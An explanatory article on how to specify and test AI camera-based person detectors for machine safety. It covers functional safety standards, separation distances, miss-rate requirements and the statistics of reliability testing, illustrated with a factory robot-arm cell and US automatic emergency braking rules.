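# Testing AI safety components such as person detectors: reliability, operating conditions and deliberate manipulation alongside functional safety

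## What does functional safety testing cover, and what does it miss in an AI component?

A person detector monitors an area and signals when someone is in it. Engineers use the signal to stop a machine, vehicle or train before it can injure anyone. Older detectors rely on simple physics. A light barrier, for example, reacts when a body interrupts a beam. Some newer detectors combine cameras with a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from training on example images instead of from a programmer's rules. Functional safety is the established discipline for checking that protective equipment works when needed, and its methods apply equally to camera detectors and light barriers. But these methods mostly address breakdowns and design errors, and a neural network can overlook a person even when every part of the detector is working properly.

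### A factory cell with a robot arm

In *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues describe a case from their work at the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS. A robot arm stands in the middle of a production hall. Trained workers move freely around it, sometimes carrying toolboxes or other loads, and automated guided vehicles transport goods. Three ceiling cameras cover the arm from different angles, so a worker hidden from one may still be visible from the other two. The arm must stop when the network detects a person nearby. The arm keeps moving when the network detects a vehicle, because a collision would not hurt anyone. The vehicles have their own conventional equipment for stopping in front of people.

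AI person detectors are attractive because they could make factories more productive. Factories usually protect workers with cages or light barriers, or by running robots far below full speed, and a plain light barrier cannot tell a worker from a vehicle.

In safety engineering, a hazard is a condition in which an accident can happen. The textbook chapter *Safety*, from a Carnegie Mellon course on machine learning, gives the example of a delivery robot that drives too fast while failing to recognise pedestrians. In the factory cell, the hazard is a moving arm with a worker within its reach. Stopping the arm is a safety function, which Pilz, a maker of safety equipment, defines as a function whose failure can immediately increase the risk. This function covers the whole chain from the camera through the computer to the switch that halts the drive. A safety component is a part that a manufacturer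 sells separately to perform such a function. IFA (2017), the workplace safety institute of the German Social Accident Insurance, explains that under European machinery law a part counts as a safety component only if its failure would endanger people and the machine could do its job without it. A camera detector sold as a finished unit for stopping robot arms would fit that description.

### What the conventional tests establish

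The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2022) defines functional safety as the part of overall safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs. Read literally, that would include recognising a person in a picture, but practice is narrower. The two main standards for machinery are ISO 13849-1, which covers machine controls of every technology, and IEC 62061, the machinery version of IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems in any industry. Under all three, engineers deal chiefly with hazards that arise when a control system fails.

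The work begins with a risk assessment of whether the injury could be irreversible, whether people are in the danger zone often or for long periods, and whether they could get out of the way in time. These factors determine the required Performance Level, one of five grades in ISO 13849-1. Each grade corresponds to a range of dangerous failure rates, meaning how often on average the safety function fails in a way that leaves people unprotected. IEC 61508 has a similar scale, the Safety Integrity Level (SIL).

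| Performance Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between them in non-stop operation | Corresponding SIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | about 1 to 11 years | none |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | about 11 to 38 years | 1 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to below 3 × 10⁻⁶ | about 38 to 114 years | 1 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | about 114 to 1,140 years | 2 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | about 1,140 to 11,400 years | 3 |

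The long times are averages over many devices. Nobody expects a single controller to run for a thousand years.

A worked example from IFA shows how engineers calculate such a figure. The knife of a paper-cutting guillotine moves only while the operator holds down two buttons, one with each hand. Because injuries are severe, the operator is always close and there is almost no chance of pulling away, this function needs level e. For the electronics, the engineers list every component, look up its failure rate in a database and, lacking better information, count half of all failures as dangerous. The microcontroller and the parts around it come to 141.7 dangerous failures per billion hours, or one in about 806 years. Adding the buttons, relays and hydraulic valves in the same chain reduces the mean time to a dangerous failure to 31.4 years.

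On its own, that chain would fail dangerously about 3.6 times per million hours, which is only level b. The guillotine does better because it has a second chain, with a different kind of chip, that can also stop the knife, and because the controls keep testing themselves. The quality of those self-tests is the diagnostic coverage:

*diagnostic coverage = rate of dangerous failures that the tests detect ÷ rate of all dangerous failures*

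For the guillotine it is 98.6%. The operator is now in danger mainly if the second chain fails before a test finds the failure in the first. The calculated rate falls to 9.7 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, just inside level e.

Engineers check such calculations by fault injection. They deliberately create a fault, for instance by cutting a wire or freezing a camera image, and see whether the self-tests detect it and the machine reaches a safe state. A fault is an abnormal condition, such as a patch of dead pixels. An error is the wrong value that results, such as the black area in the image. A failure is the end of the intended behaviour, such as when an arm keeps moving towards a worker. For automated vehicles, *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) released a toolkit with 41 routines that alter recorded images to imitate camera problems at four levels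 of severity. The routines help engineers see how detection software copes with the symptoms of a fault, but checking whether a particular camera would report its own cracked lens still requires a test on the hardware.

Components fail at random times, whereas design mistakes are in every copy of the product from the start and take effect whenever certain conditions occur. Engineers call these mistakes systematic faults, and only a change to the design, manufacturing, operating method or documentation removes them. Redundancy gives limited protection. IFA points out that one voltage surge can disable two controllers that back each other up.

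Code does not wear out, so all software faults are systematic. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) explains that this is why safety standards set no target failure probabilities for software. Developers instead follow a strict process. They specify what the software must do, have the specification reviewed, derive the design and code from it, and test each stage against the document from the previous stage. They must take more of these measures when the required Performance Level is higher.

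### What changes when the detector is trained

Functional safety testing presupposes a specification, and nobody can write one for "a person". Kurzidem and colleagues call it a paradox that machine learning is most useful where a formal specification is impossible. The training images have to serve as the specification instead. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) quotes the slogan "data is the new specification".

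The training set is always incomplete because nobody can collect an image of every possible situation, so developers rely on the network responding sensibly to images that fall between those it was trained on. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists several ordinary reasons why this goes wrong. Training tends to favour common cases over rare ones, and the people who label the images make mistakes. A network may also come to depend on an accidental cue, like the system that relied on snow in the background to tell bears from dogs. A code review would find none of these problems, because the code that runs the network can be entirely correct.

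Developers can at least write down the conditions under which the detector has to work, known as the operational design domain (ODD). Kurzidem and colleagues divide theirs into the environment (lighting and dust, for example), the things that move (people, vehicles and loads) and the layout of the hall. One entry limits walking speed to 1,600 millimetres per second and the speed of arms and legs to 2,000. A worker who runs is outside the domain, so a detector that passes every test within it may still fail for that worker. The original difficulty also remains, because the ODD specifies where and when the detector must recognise people but not what a person looks like.

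The software section of the current edition of ISO 13849-1 contains no specific requirements for AI, according to *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a summary from the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV).

### Is a neural network random?

*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) attributes new safety concerns partly to the "stochastic nature of AI algorithms". *VEDLIoT* (2022) goes further and concludes from the "probabilistic nature of deep learning" that software no longer has only systematic faults.

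A miss by an ordinary detector is generally more like a software bug than a worn-out relay. Once training is over and the network's parameters are fixed, the network is a mathematical function. As Pai (2025) explains in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, an identical input therefore always produces the same response, and if that response is wrong, it is wrong every time. Exceptions include networks that continue to learn in use and processors that round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next, which can change the result for a borderline image.

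What does vary is the stream of images. Pai defines the network's probability of failure as a sum over all possible inputs:

*P(failure) = Σ P(x) × w(x), where w(x) is 1 if the network is wrong on input x and 0 if it is right*

The only random element is P(x), the probability that input x occurs. Bensalem and colleagues give the same sum, weighting each input by the operational profile, which describes how often each kind of situation occurs in use. They note that the result is equivalent to the probability of failure on demand, a measure in IEC 61508.

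For example, suppose a detector misses every worker who crouches with their back to the cameras and detects everyone else. In one hall, such workers account for 1 in 200 encounters (occasions on which a person enters the monitored area), so the detector fails in 0.5% of encounters. In a second hall, where the machines need servicing at floor level, they account for 1 in 20, so the same detector, with its network unchanged, fails in 5%.

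Because the faults are systematic, another look at an unchanged scene is likely to produce the same miss, whereas a random error would probably disappear at the second attempt. The failure rate also depends on where the detector is used, so a manufacturer's figure may not hold in a customer's factory. *VEDLIoT* still reaches the right practical conclusion, that safety standards for neural networks must cover the data as well. Estimating a failure probability also still makes sense for systematic faults. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* defends this for data-driven components on the grounds that some faults very probably remain and that good methods exist for estimating how often use will activate them.

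### Hazards without a fault

A weakness like the one with crouching workers is a functional insufficiency, meaning a shortfall in specification or performance that causes a hazard even though nothing is broken. The circumstance that exposes it, here the crouching, is a triggering condition.

Kurzidem and colleagues found three groups of such cases in their laboratory version of the cell. Sometimes an object, such as a box the worker was carrying, hid part of the body. Sometimes the pose was unusual, as when a worker bent down to tie a shoe; people in most training sets stand or walk. Unfamiliar clothing, such as a fire protection suit, could also keep the network from recognising a person. The network missed 1,897 of the 7,532 people the team had marked in 2,520 test frames, about a quarter. The team had looked for difficult cases on purpose, so the figure is not a forecast for a normal working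 day. None of the three groups involves a defective part, so these misses would remain even with perfect hardware.

ISO 21448 is the standard for hazards of this kind. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF) of road vehicles, although the Fraunhofer team also uses its terms for the factory. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), developers identify functional insufficiencies and the conditions that trigger them, set criteria for the risk that may remain, and plan tests to show that the system meets those criteria. They must also monitor the system in the field after release. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse.

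Possenti and colleagues assign defects in a camera's hardware, calibration and software to functional safety, and environmental interference such as fog or rain to ISO 21448. Blur from a loose lens therefore falls under functional safety and similar blur from steam under ISO 21448, although the network may receive much the same image. A factory needs both analyses, and somebody has to check the cases where a slightly defective camera operates in bad light.

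Abbaspour and colleagues show how engineers can miss a hazard when they rely on the conventional analysis alone. They examined a driver assistance feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. Because the driver remains responsible for the car, the conventional analysis placed unintended activation in the lowest class, which carries no special safety requirements. A second analysis under ISO 21448 found that the perception system might wrongly judge a road suitable, and the driver would let go of the wheel where the car still needed steering, which could cause severe injuries. The size of this risk remains unknown, because the team assumed for the example that it exceeded the acceptable limit.

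### Misses and false alarms

A detector can miss a person who is present (a false negative), so the arm keeps moving. It can also raise a false alarm (a false positive) by mistaking something else, such as a vehicle, for a person, so the arm stops unnecessarily.

Functional safety makes a similar distinction between dangerous failures and safe ones, which only interrupt production. False alarms interrupt production too, but they belong in the safety assessment because workers bypass protective devices that get in their way. A detector that reported a person in every image would never miss anybody, but the arm would never move, and somebody would eventually disconnect the detector. DGUV reports that ISO 13849-1 now requires designers to minimise any motivation for bypassing protective devices. False alarms also limit how far misses can be reduced. Detectors typically give each candidate object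 a score and report a person above some threshold, and lowering the threshold detects more people but sets off more false alarms.

### Four further questions for the tests

Counting a detector's errors only makes sense once someone has decided how well it must perform, including the distance at which it must recognise a worker and the time it may take. Checking against this minimum catches a detector that works consistently but not well enough for the job. For example, a detector that finds every worker half a second too late for a robot arm to stop would still get a perfect score in a simple count of detections.

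Reliability testing estimates how often the detector fails to meet that minimum. A few successful demonstrations reveal very little about this, because a detector that misses one person in a thousand would still pass fifty independent trials without a miss about 95% of the time. The testing has to include enough encounters, in realistic proportions, to expose such rare errors and support a statement about the failure rate.

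A detector can have a good average detection rate and still almost never find certain people. If workers in fire suits make up one encounter in 10,000, missing all of them hardly changes the overall rate, but leaves them unprotected from the arm. Testers look for such clusters of misses under real operating conditions, across different lighting, clothing, posture and layout. They also have to examine the detector's uncertainty, because some situations will be new to everyone. The National Academies argue that a system should respond when its sensing is unsure, as a car might slow down until its cameras can identify an object ahead. Testers need to look in particular for confident misses, where the detector is wrong and gives the rest of the system no reason for caution.

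Finally, someone may deliberately try to make the detector fail. The chapter *Safety* describes an attack in which a few small stickers at chosen points on a stop sign made a recognition system classify it as a speed limit sign. Such a pattern would almost never arise by accident, so its weight in Pai's sum is close to zero, and neither a large sample of normal encounters nor a test in bad weather is likely to contain it. An attacker who knows the pattern can produce it at will, so testers have to search for such inputs as an attacker would. DGUV notes that ISO 13849-1 does not cover IT security, although according to the standard, security problems can affect safety functions.

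## What must a person detector achieve, and how is the minimum set?

The minimum performance a person detector must achieve depends on the machine it has to stop. Engineers start from the injuries the machine could cause and derive a figure they can test the network against. In the factory cell, they use a risk assessment to determine the required Performance Level, then derive a requirement for the whole system, and from that a requirement for the network.

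### From the risk of injury to the network

ISO 12100, the basic standard for safe machine design, governs the risk assessment. Designers list the hazards and estimate the risk from each. They first try to remove a hazard through design, for instance by choosing a lighter or slower arm, and then use guards and protective devices for the risk that remains. The requirements for the person detector are therefore lower when the arm is lighter or slower.

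ISO 13849-1 uses a decision tree to convert the remaining risk into a Performance Level. Irreversible injuries normally lead to level c or higher, and reversible ones to level c or lower. The exact level depends on exposure and the chance of escape.

Kurzidem and colleagues assessed their robot arm this way and derived a system requirement, SR01: "Improbable forceful collision of robot-arm with human personnel." They divided SR01 among the parts of the system, including physical safeguards and control software. They assigned the network MLSR01, which requires a "sufficiently low" miss rate within the operational design domain (ODD). They defined "sufficiently low" by Performance Level b, which requires fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, but did not give the ratings behind that choice. An arm that could crush a hand would normally need at least level c. The limit at level d is ten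 times stricter than at level b.

The units in MLSR01 do not match. The team measured misses per frame (about a quarter, on deliberately difficult images), while the limit applies per hour. To connect the two, engineers need to know how often people come near the arm:

*dangerous failures per hour = encounters per hour × probability of a miss per encounter*

If workers approach the arm 20 times an hour, the detector may miss at most one encounter in 2 million to stay within level b. If someone approaches only once in an eight-hour shift, it may miss one in 12,500. The same Performance Level therefore requires a miss rate 160 times lower in the first case. Both limits are too lenient, because they leave no allowance for failures of the cameras, the computer and the switches in the same chain. ISO 13849-1 sets no failure rate for software, so applying its hourly limit to a network goes beyond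 the standard.

### How far away and how soon

The requirement also needs a time limit, which engineers calculate for conventional safeguards with ISO 13855. The current edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), defines the separation distance as the minimum distance between the point where the safeguard reacts and the danger zone. This distance must be long enough for the dangerous movement to end before any part of the body reaches the danger zone.

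The previous edition used the formula S = K × T + C, where K is the speed of approach, T the time until the machine is safe, and C an allowance for how far someone can reach past the safeguard before it reacts. As Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* explains, the 2024 edition has separate terms for reach (DDS) and for other factors such as measurement uncertainty (Z):

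*S = (K × T) + DDS + Z*

K is 1,600 millimetres per second for walking and 2,000 for a moving hand, although designers may use 1,600 for distances above half a metre. T covers the response time of the safety controls, the machine's stopping time and a tolerance.

Suppose the cameras, network and controls need 0.3 seconds, the robot arm needs another 0.4 seconds to stop, and the tolerance is 0.1 seconds. A worker walks 1,280 millimetres in these 0.8 seconds. Adding 850 millimetres for an outstretched arm and 100 for measurement uncertainty gives a separation distance of 2,230 millimetres. The detector must react while the worker is still at least that far from the area the robot arm can reach.

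Designers may prefer to measure from the arm's current position, which lets people work closer to it. They must then add the distance the arm travels before it stops. For constant braking, Pilz calculates this distance as the arm's speed multiplied by T, minus the distance saved by braking, plus any distance gained if the arm is still accelerating when the stop signal arrives. An arm that moves steadily at 1,000 millimetres per second and brakes evenly over 0.4 seconds adds 600 millimetres, for a total of 2,830 millimetres.

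Neural networks fit this scheme less well than light barriers. Light barriers react almost at once, but a network may need several frames before its score for a person crosses the threshold. Every tenth of a second of delay adds 160 millimetres to the distance. Kurzidem and colleagues consider combining nine consecutive frames to reduce misses, but at ten frames per second this takes about 0.9 seconds, in which a worker walks 1.4 metres. The requirement must therefore set the miss rate and the deadline together. Pilz also notes that engineers who measure T use the highest of ten measurements. Ten may be enough for a brake, but a network's delay depends on the scene, and ten trials with an upright worker don't measure the delay for a crouching one.

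When a person can stand completely inside the protected area, ISO 13855 requires extra measures against an unexpected restart, in addition to stopping the arm. A detector that stops the arm for an approaching worker but stops detecting them when they kneel could allow the arm to restart, so the detection requirement must also cover people who remain inside the area. The standard does not cover running, jumping or falling, and it applies only to people aged 14 or over.

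### What a complete requirement contains

The table sets out a complete requirement for the factory cell. The values are illustrative and continue the examples above.

| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| People | Anyone aged 14 or over, including workers who crouch, carry a box or wear a fire suit |
| Distance | 2,230 mm from the area the arm can reach |
| Time | Stop signal within 0.3 seconds of a worker crossing that line, maintained until the worker has left |
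| Conditions | The lighting, dust, walking speed and layout stated in the ODD |
| Misses | At most 1 in 4 million encounters, with a separate limit for each known difficult group |
| False stops | At most one per eight-hour shift |

The limit on misses assumes level b, 20 encounters an hour, and half of the permitted failure rate reserved for the rest of the chain.

False stops can affect safety, because workers have a reason to bypass the robot arm's detector if it keeps interrupting them. Some engineers would still leave false stops out of a safety requirement. In their Chalmers University thesis, *Functional safety approval of an AI-based person-detecting safety product*, Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson (2026) built a face recognition system for the entrance to a dangerous area. They treated letting in an unauthorised person as the critical failure, and turning away an authorised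 one as a usability issue. That distinction holds only as long as people who are wrongly turned away don't prop the gate open.

Even a low error rate per frame can cause many false stops. A detector that evaluates ten frames per second makes 36,000 decisions an hour, or 288,000 in an eight-hour shift. If it wrongly reports a person in one out of 10,000 empty frames, and every report stops the arm, the arm will stop about 29 times in a shift. To meet the limit in the table, the detector could make no more than one false report in 288,000 frames. Developers could get closer to this limit by requiring several positive frames in a row before the arm stops, but this would use up part of the 0.3 seconds.

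### Counting the misses that matter

Developers usually compare detectors by their mean average precision (mAP). Precision is the share of reported objects that are real, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector reports. Average precision summarises the trade-off between the two as the area under the precision-recall curve, which covers all detection thresholds. mAP is the mean of the average precision for each type of object, here people and vehicles.

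Mean average precision (mAP) is useful for choosing between networks, but a poor basis for a safety requirement. It combines results across many thresholds, while a detector in a factory runs at only one. It also averages across classes, so good results on vehicles can hide poor results on people. Kurzidem and colleagues warn that a network with a high mAP may still make systematic errors, and recommend measures that suit the safety requirement, such as the absolute numbers of misses and false alarms.

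Counting misses can also mislead if the unit is wrong. Suppose two detectors each observe 100 encounters of 20 frames, and neither raises a false alarm. Detector A misses one frame in every encounter. Detector B misses every frame in three encounters, the only ones in which a worker crouches beside the arm, and none in the other 97. Detector B misses fewer frames than A (60 against 100), but it never detects a crouching worker.

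| Measure | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| mAP | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Frames missed | 100 of 2,000 (5%) | 60 of 2,000 (3%) |
| Encounters missed | 0 of 100 | 3 of 100 |
| Encounters with crouching workers missed | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Detector B scores better on the first two measures, but it is the one that would leave the arm moving next to a worker. A safety requirement should therefore count encounters, and treat an encounter as missed if no stop signal arrives by the deadline. Results for each group should appear beside the total, because even "3 of 100" does not show that detector B never recognises a crouching worker.

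Some misses are also more dangerous than others. Suppose the arm moves slowly in 90 of 100 encounters and at full speed in the other ten, and the risk assessment gives each fast encounter ten times the weight of a slow one. Two misses always give a plain miss rate of 2%, but the weighted rate is about 1% (2 ÷ 190) if the arm was moving slowly both times and about 11% (20 ÷ 190) if it was moving at full speed. Engineers can also weight misses by distance. The weights are a matter of judgement, and a developer who chose them after seeing the results could make a poor detector look good. It is safer to set them during the risk assessment and to report the plain counts as well.

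### From test pieces to people

Conventional sensors have a much simpler minimum. IEC 61496, the series of standards for light curtains, laser scanners and similar equipment, uses test pieces, which are standard objects such as a cylinder as thick as a finger or a leg. A sensor has the required detection capability if it detects the specified test piece in the specified zone.

Testing with a cylinder works for a light curtain because any opaque object interrupts a beam. If a cylinder 30 millimetres thick always triggers the curtain, a hand of the same thickness will too. Neural networks respond to appearance, and a good person detector should not react to a cylinder. A realistic dummy is a better test, but detecting it in one pose and one set of clothes is little evidence that the detector will recognise people in others.

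A newer document, IEC TS 62998-1, covers sensors that do not fit the older scheme. It applies only where a product standard such as IEC 61496 is missing or lacks some of the necessary provisions (IEC, 2019). According to BSI's *Safety of machinery*, IEC TS 62998-1 covers sensors that distinguish people from other objects, as the factory cell's detector must distinguish workers from vehicles. In public places, such a sensor may also need to detect wheelchairs, walking sticks and infusion stands.

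The IEC specification *Safety of machinery* (2019) has performance classes for sensors and a table that links them to the safety performance the application requires. Sensor makers must consider the types of object the sensor has to detect, the objects' physical properties and the influence of the environment. The specification limits how often environmental interference may cause a dangerous loss of detection, and sets a minimum probability for the sensor's decisions. These provisions are more relevant to the problem of neural networks than a component failure rate is.

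The specification still has a separate clause on test pieces, and a companion document, IEC (2023), gives guidance on choosing representative physical properties, including materials, for each sensor technology. For a camera, this could mean testing with several kinds of work clothing. Kurzidem and colleagues found that ISO 12100 and related standards give little guidance on which neural networks to use or which metrics can demonstrate safety, so developers still have to work out much of the detail themselves.

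A full international standard is due to replace the specification. iTeh Standards' *Varnost strojev*, a Slovenian catalogue entry that includes part of the draft, shows that voting closed on May 1, 2026 and gives September 2027 as the publication date. The draft adds requirements on hazards from security vulnerabilities and rules for simulation models.

### A minimum set by law

New light vehicles in the United States will have to brake automatically for pedestrians in a prescribed set of tests. *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), sets out these tests. The law prescribes no such test course for factory detectors.

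| Test with a mannequin | Car's speed | Mannequin's speed | Lighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult crossing from the right | 10–60 km/h | 5 km/h | Daylight; also darkness if the adult would meet the middle of the car |
| Adult crossing from the left | 10–60 km/h | 8 km/h | Daylight |
| Child emerging from behind two parked cars | 10–50 km/h | 5 km/h | Daylight |
| Adult standing in the car's path | 10–55 km/h | 0 km/h | Daylight and darkness |
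| Adult walking ahead in the same direction | 10–65 km/h | 5 km/h | Daylight and darkness |

To pass, the car must warn the driver and brake by itself, without touching the mannequin. The driver does not brake. Testers may choose any speed within the range. They repeat the dark tests with low and high beams.

Under the rule, testers also check for false alarms by driving the car at 80 km/h over a steel plate in the road and between two parked cars. In both cases, the system must add less than 0.25 g of braking, a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity, to whatever the driver applies. Manufacturers may not fit a general off switch, although there are exceptions for police vehicles and for situations such as towing. The system must also alert the driver if obstructed sensors degrade its performance.

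The rule sets a definite but narrow minimum for pedestrian detection. Tests take place in daylight of at least 2,000 lux or darkness of at most 0.2 lux, which leaves out dusk and most street lighting. They also exclude rain, fog, a low sun directly ahead or behind, and mannequins crouching or lying on the ground. The rule sets no permitted miss rate, so a car can pass every run without anyone knowing how often it would fail on the road.

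The rule's legal status is still unsettled. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) adopted it in May 2024. In November 2024 the agency denied most requests to revise it but corrected an error in the test with the hidden child and made other changes, according to the Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). Carmakers challenged the rule in court in January 2025. As of April 2026, the case had been on hold since February 2025, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* by Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026).

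On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed to move the main compliance date for its automatic emergency braking mandate from September 2029 to September 2031. The proposal is open to public comment for 60 days after publication, and the 2029 date remains in force for now, although the announcement's headline, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, makes the change sound final. The agency argues that the technology has advanced more slowly than expected. In its preliminary tests, cars from the 2025 model year had trouble avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light. The agency is also asking for data on false braking. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes a road safety group that calls the delay unnecessary and dangerous.

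### When to fix the pass mark

NHTSA fixed its pass mark years before carmakers have to meet it, but Kurzidem and colleagues think nobody can derive definite performance requirements for a network at the start, because developers begin with an incomplete understanding of the problem. They propose a cycle in which developers set provisional requirements, collect data, train and test the network, and study its misses. The developers then revise whichever part offers the best remedy, and repeat the cycle until the evidence is sufficient. For example, when the team discovered that its detector overlooked people tying their shoes, it could add a motion detector instead of setting stricter requirements for the network.

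An independent assessor needs a pass mark before the test. Otherwise, a developer whose detector misses a person in one of every 500 encounters could decide afterwards that one in 400 is acceptable, and any detector could pass this way.

Much of this disagreement disappears once the requirements on the system are separated from those on the network. The severity of the injuries, the arm's stopping time and the tolerable number of false stops do not depend on how a network learns, so engineers can determine them before training begins. NHTSA's rule also sets requirements on the system, specifying what the car must do and leaving the choice of sensors and software to the manufacturer. Developers cannot know in advance how much the network must contribute. Two cameras with mediocre networks may be enough if they rarely miss the same person, which developers can only find out by testing them.

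The criteria can therefore be set in stages. The developer and the assessor first agree on the system requirements, including the separation distance and the Performance Level. The pass marks for the network remain provisional during development. Before the final test, the developer freezes the network, its threshold, the list of groups, the metrics and the pass marks, and then tests on data not used in development. A detector that fails goes back into development, and its next final test needs fresh data.

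Some properties of the network can be given a definite threshold from the start. Kurzidem and colleagues give the example of a rule that very slight noise in a clear image may cause no more than 0.01% new errors. Such a threshold is easy to test, but it is not derived from the risk of injury, so a network could meet it and still miss every worker in a fire suit.

Staging does not determine what developers should do when the system as a whole cannot meet its requirement. Kurzidem and colleagues write that the developers must then renegotiate the requirement with the stakeholders. Workers can still be as safe as originally planned if the parties agree on a slower arm or a fence on one side of the cell. But if they agree on a higher permitted miss rate with the same arm and the same access, workers face more risk, and the assessor has good reason to insist on a new risk assessment before accepting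 the higher rate.

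## How much testing shows that the detector is reliable enough?

The requirement for the factory cell allows the detector to miss at most one encounter in 4 million. Observing 1,000 encounters without a miss provides far too little evidence to confirm that rate. Basic statistics gives the number of encounters needed, but for strict requirements it is so large that few developers could run the test. Researchers therefore look for other evidence to supplement the tests.

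### A test without a single miss

Suppose a detector misses each encounter with probability p, independently of all the others. The probability that it detects n encounters in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester sets p to the permitted limit and makes the test long enough that a detector at the limit would rarely pass, with a probability of at most α:

*(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α, so n ≥ ln(α) ÷ ln(1 − p)*

An α of 5% corresponds to 95% confidence. The tester then needs about 3 ÷ p encounters (the rule of three), because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

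| Permitted miss rate | Encounters without a miss, 95% confidence | Encounters without a miss, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 4 million | 12 million | 18.4 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 46 million |

The test can continue after a miss, but it then has to be longer. At 95% confidence, it needs about 4.7 ÷ p encounters in total if the detector misses once and about 6.3 ÷ p if it misses twice.

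The test also fails many good detectors. A detector whose true miss rate is half the permitted limit passes only about 22% of the time, and one whose miss rate is a tenth of the limit still fails about a quarter of the time. Developers who want to pass at the first attempt therefore need a miss rate well below the limit.

A pass is weaker evidence if the developer repeated the test until the detector passed. A detector exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing each attempt, but a 51% chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts. This is true even if each attempt uses fresh test data, so an assessor needs to know how many tests the developer ran before the successful one.

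The calculation also assumes that the encounters are independent and occur in realistic proportions. A hundred approaches by one worker in the same overalls and under the same lamp are closer to one independent encounter than to a hundred.

### From encounters to years

Performance Levels limit dangerous failures per hour, so testers have to multiply the miss probability by the number of encounters per hour. If people approach the robot arm ten times an hour and the limit is one dangerous failure in a million hours, the upper limit of level d, the detector may miss one encounter in 10 million. To show this, the tester needs 30 million encounters without a miss, which would take 3 million hours, or about 340 years of continuous operation.

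The required test time depends only on the permitted number of misses per hour, so a busier hall does not shorten the test. Twice as many encounters per hour provide data twice as fast, but they also halve the permitted miss rate per encounter.

| Performance Level | Upper limit per hour | Encounters without a miss, at 10 per hour | Time for one device |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁴ | 300,000 | 3.4 years |
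| b | 10⁻⁵ | 3 million | 34 years |
| c | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 10 million | 114 years |
| d | 10⁻⁶ | 30 million | 342 years |
| e | 10⁻⁷ | 300 million | 3,420 years |

These times assume that the network may use up the whole limit. If the cameras, computer and switches take half of it, the times double.

A manufacturer could collect the hours faster by running many cells at once. With 342 identical cells, the test for level d takes one year. However, the hours can only be added together if every cell runs the same detector, because *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires all tests behind a reliability claim to use the same version of the software. If a developer retrains the network after eight months to correct a weakness, the result is a new version and the hours have to be counted from zero again.

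Testers also have to identify every miss, because an unnoticed miss counts as a success and makes the detector look better than it is. The detector does not record the people it fails to detect, so the cells need a second source of information, such as a light barrier or human reviewers who watch the recordings.

Staged encounters provide evidence faster, but still not nearly enough. If volunteers approach the arm once a minute, 10,000 encounters take about four working weeks. If the detector misses none of them, the test shows that its miss rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At ten encounters an hour, that could still mean one miss every 333 hours, about 3,000 times the limit for level d.

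### When a miss does no harm

Not every missed worker gets hurt. The arm may be standing still or turning away, or the worker may step back in time. It is tempting to include this in the calculation:

*injuries per hour = encounters per hour × probability of a miss × probability of injury after a miss*

If one miss in 20 led to an injury, the detector would be allowed to miss one encounter in 500,000 instead of one in 10 million. The test would shrink to 1.5 million encounters, which would take 17 years.

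This shortcut can count the same circumstance twice. When engineers choose the Performance Level, they already consider how often people are in danger and whether they could escape. An arm that workers can easily avoid gets a lower level and a more lenient limit. The limit applies to failures that leave people unprotected, whether or not anyone is injured, so engineers cannot also exclude failures in which nobody was hurt. They can exclude encounters in which the safety function was not needed, for instance because the arm was already switched off.

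The share of harmful misses also has to be estimated from the misses themselves, rather than from all encounters. Perhaps only one encounter in 20 takes place close to the arm, but workers may crouch mainly to service it. If the detector misses only crouching workers, nearly all of its misses happen where the arm can hit someone.

### Nine frames instead of one

Kurzidem and colleagues tried to reach a strict limit with a much smaller test. The miss rate on their difficult test images was 0.2518, and their limit was the 10⁻⁵ of level b. They argued that the system does not have to rely on a single frame. If it combines n consecutive frames and one detection among them is enough, it overlooks a person only when all n frames fail:

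*0.2518ⁿ < 10⁻⁵*

Eight frames give 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ and nine give 4.1 × 10⁻⁶, so they concluded that nine frames satisfy the requirement.

They state that the calculation works only if the frames are statistically independent, meaning that there are no systematic errors or functional insufficiencies. But their own test had revealed such insufficiencies. At ten frames per second, someone who ties a shoe for five seconds appears in 50 almost identical frames. A network that fails on the first will probably fail on most of the others.

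A simple model shows how much this matters. Let q be the share of encounters that the detector misses in every frame, and p the miss rate per frame in all other encounters, where the frames are independent. The probability of missing an encounter is then:

*P = q + (1 − q) × pⁿ*

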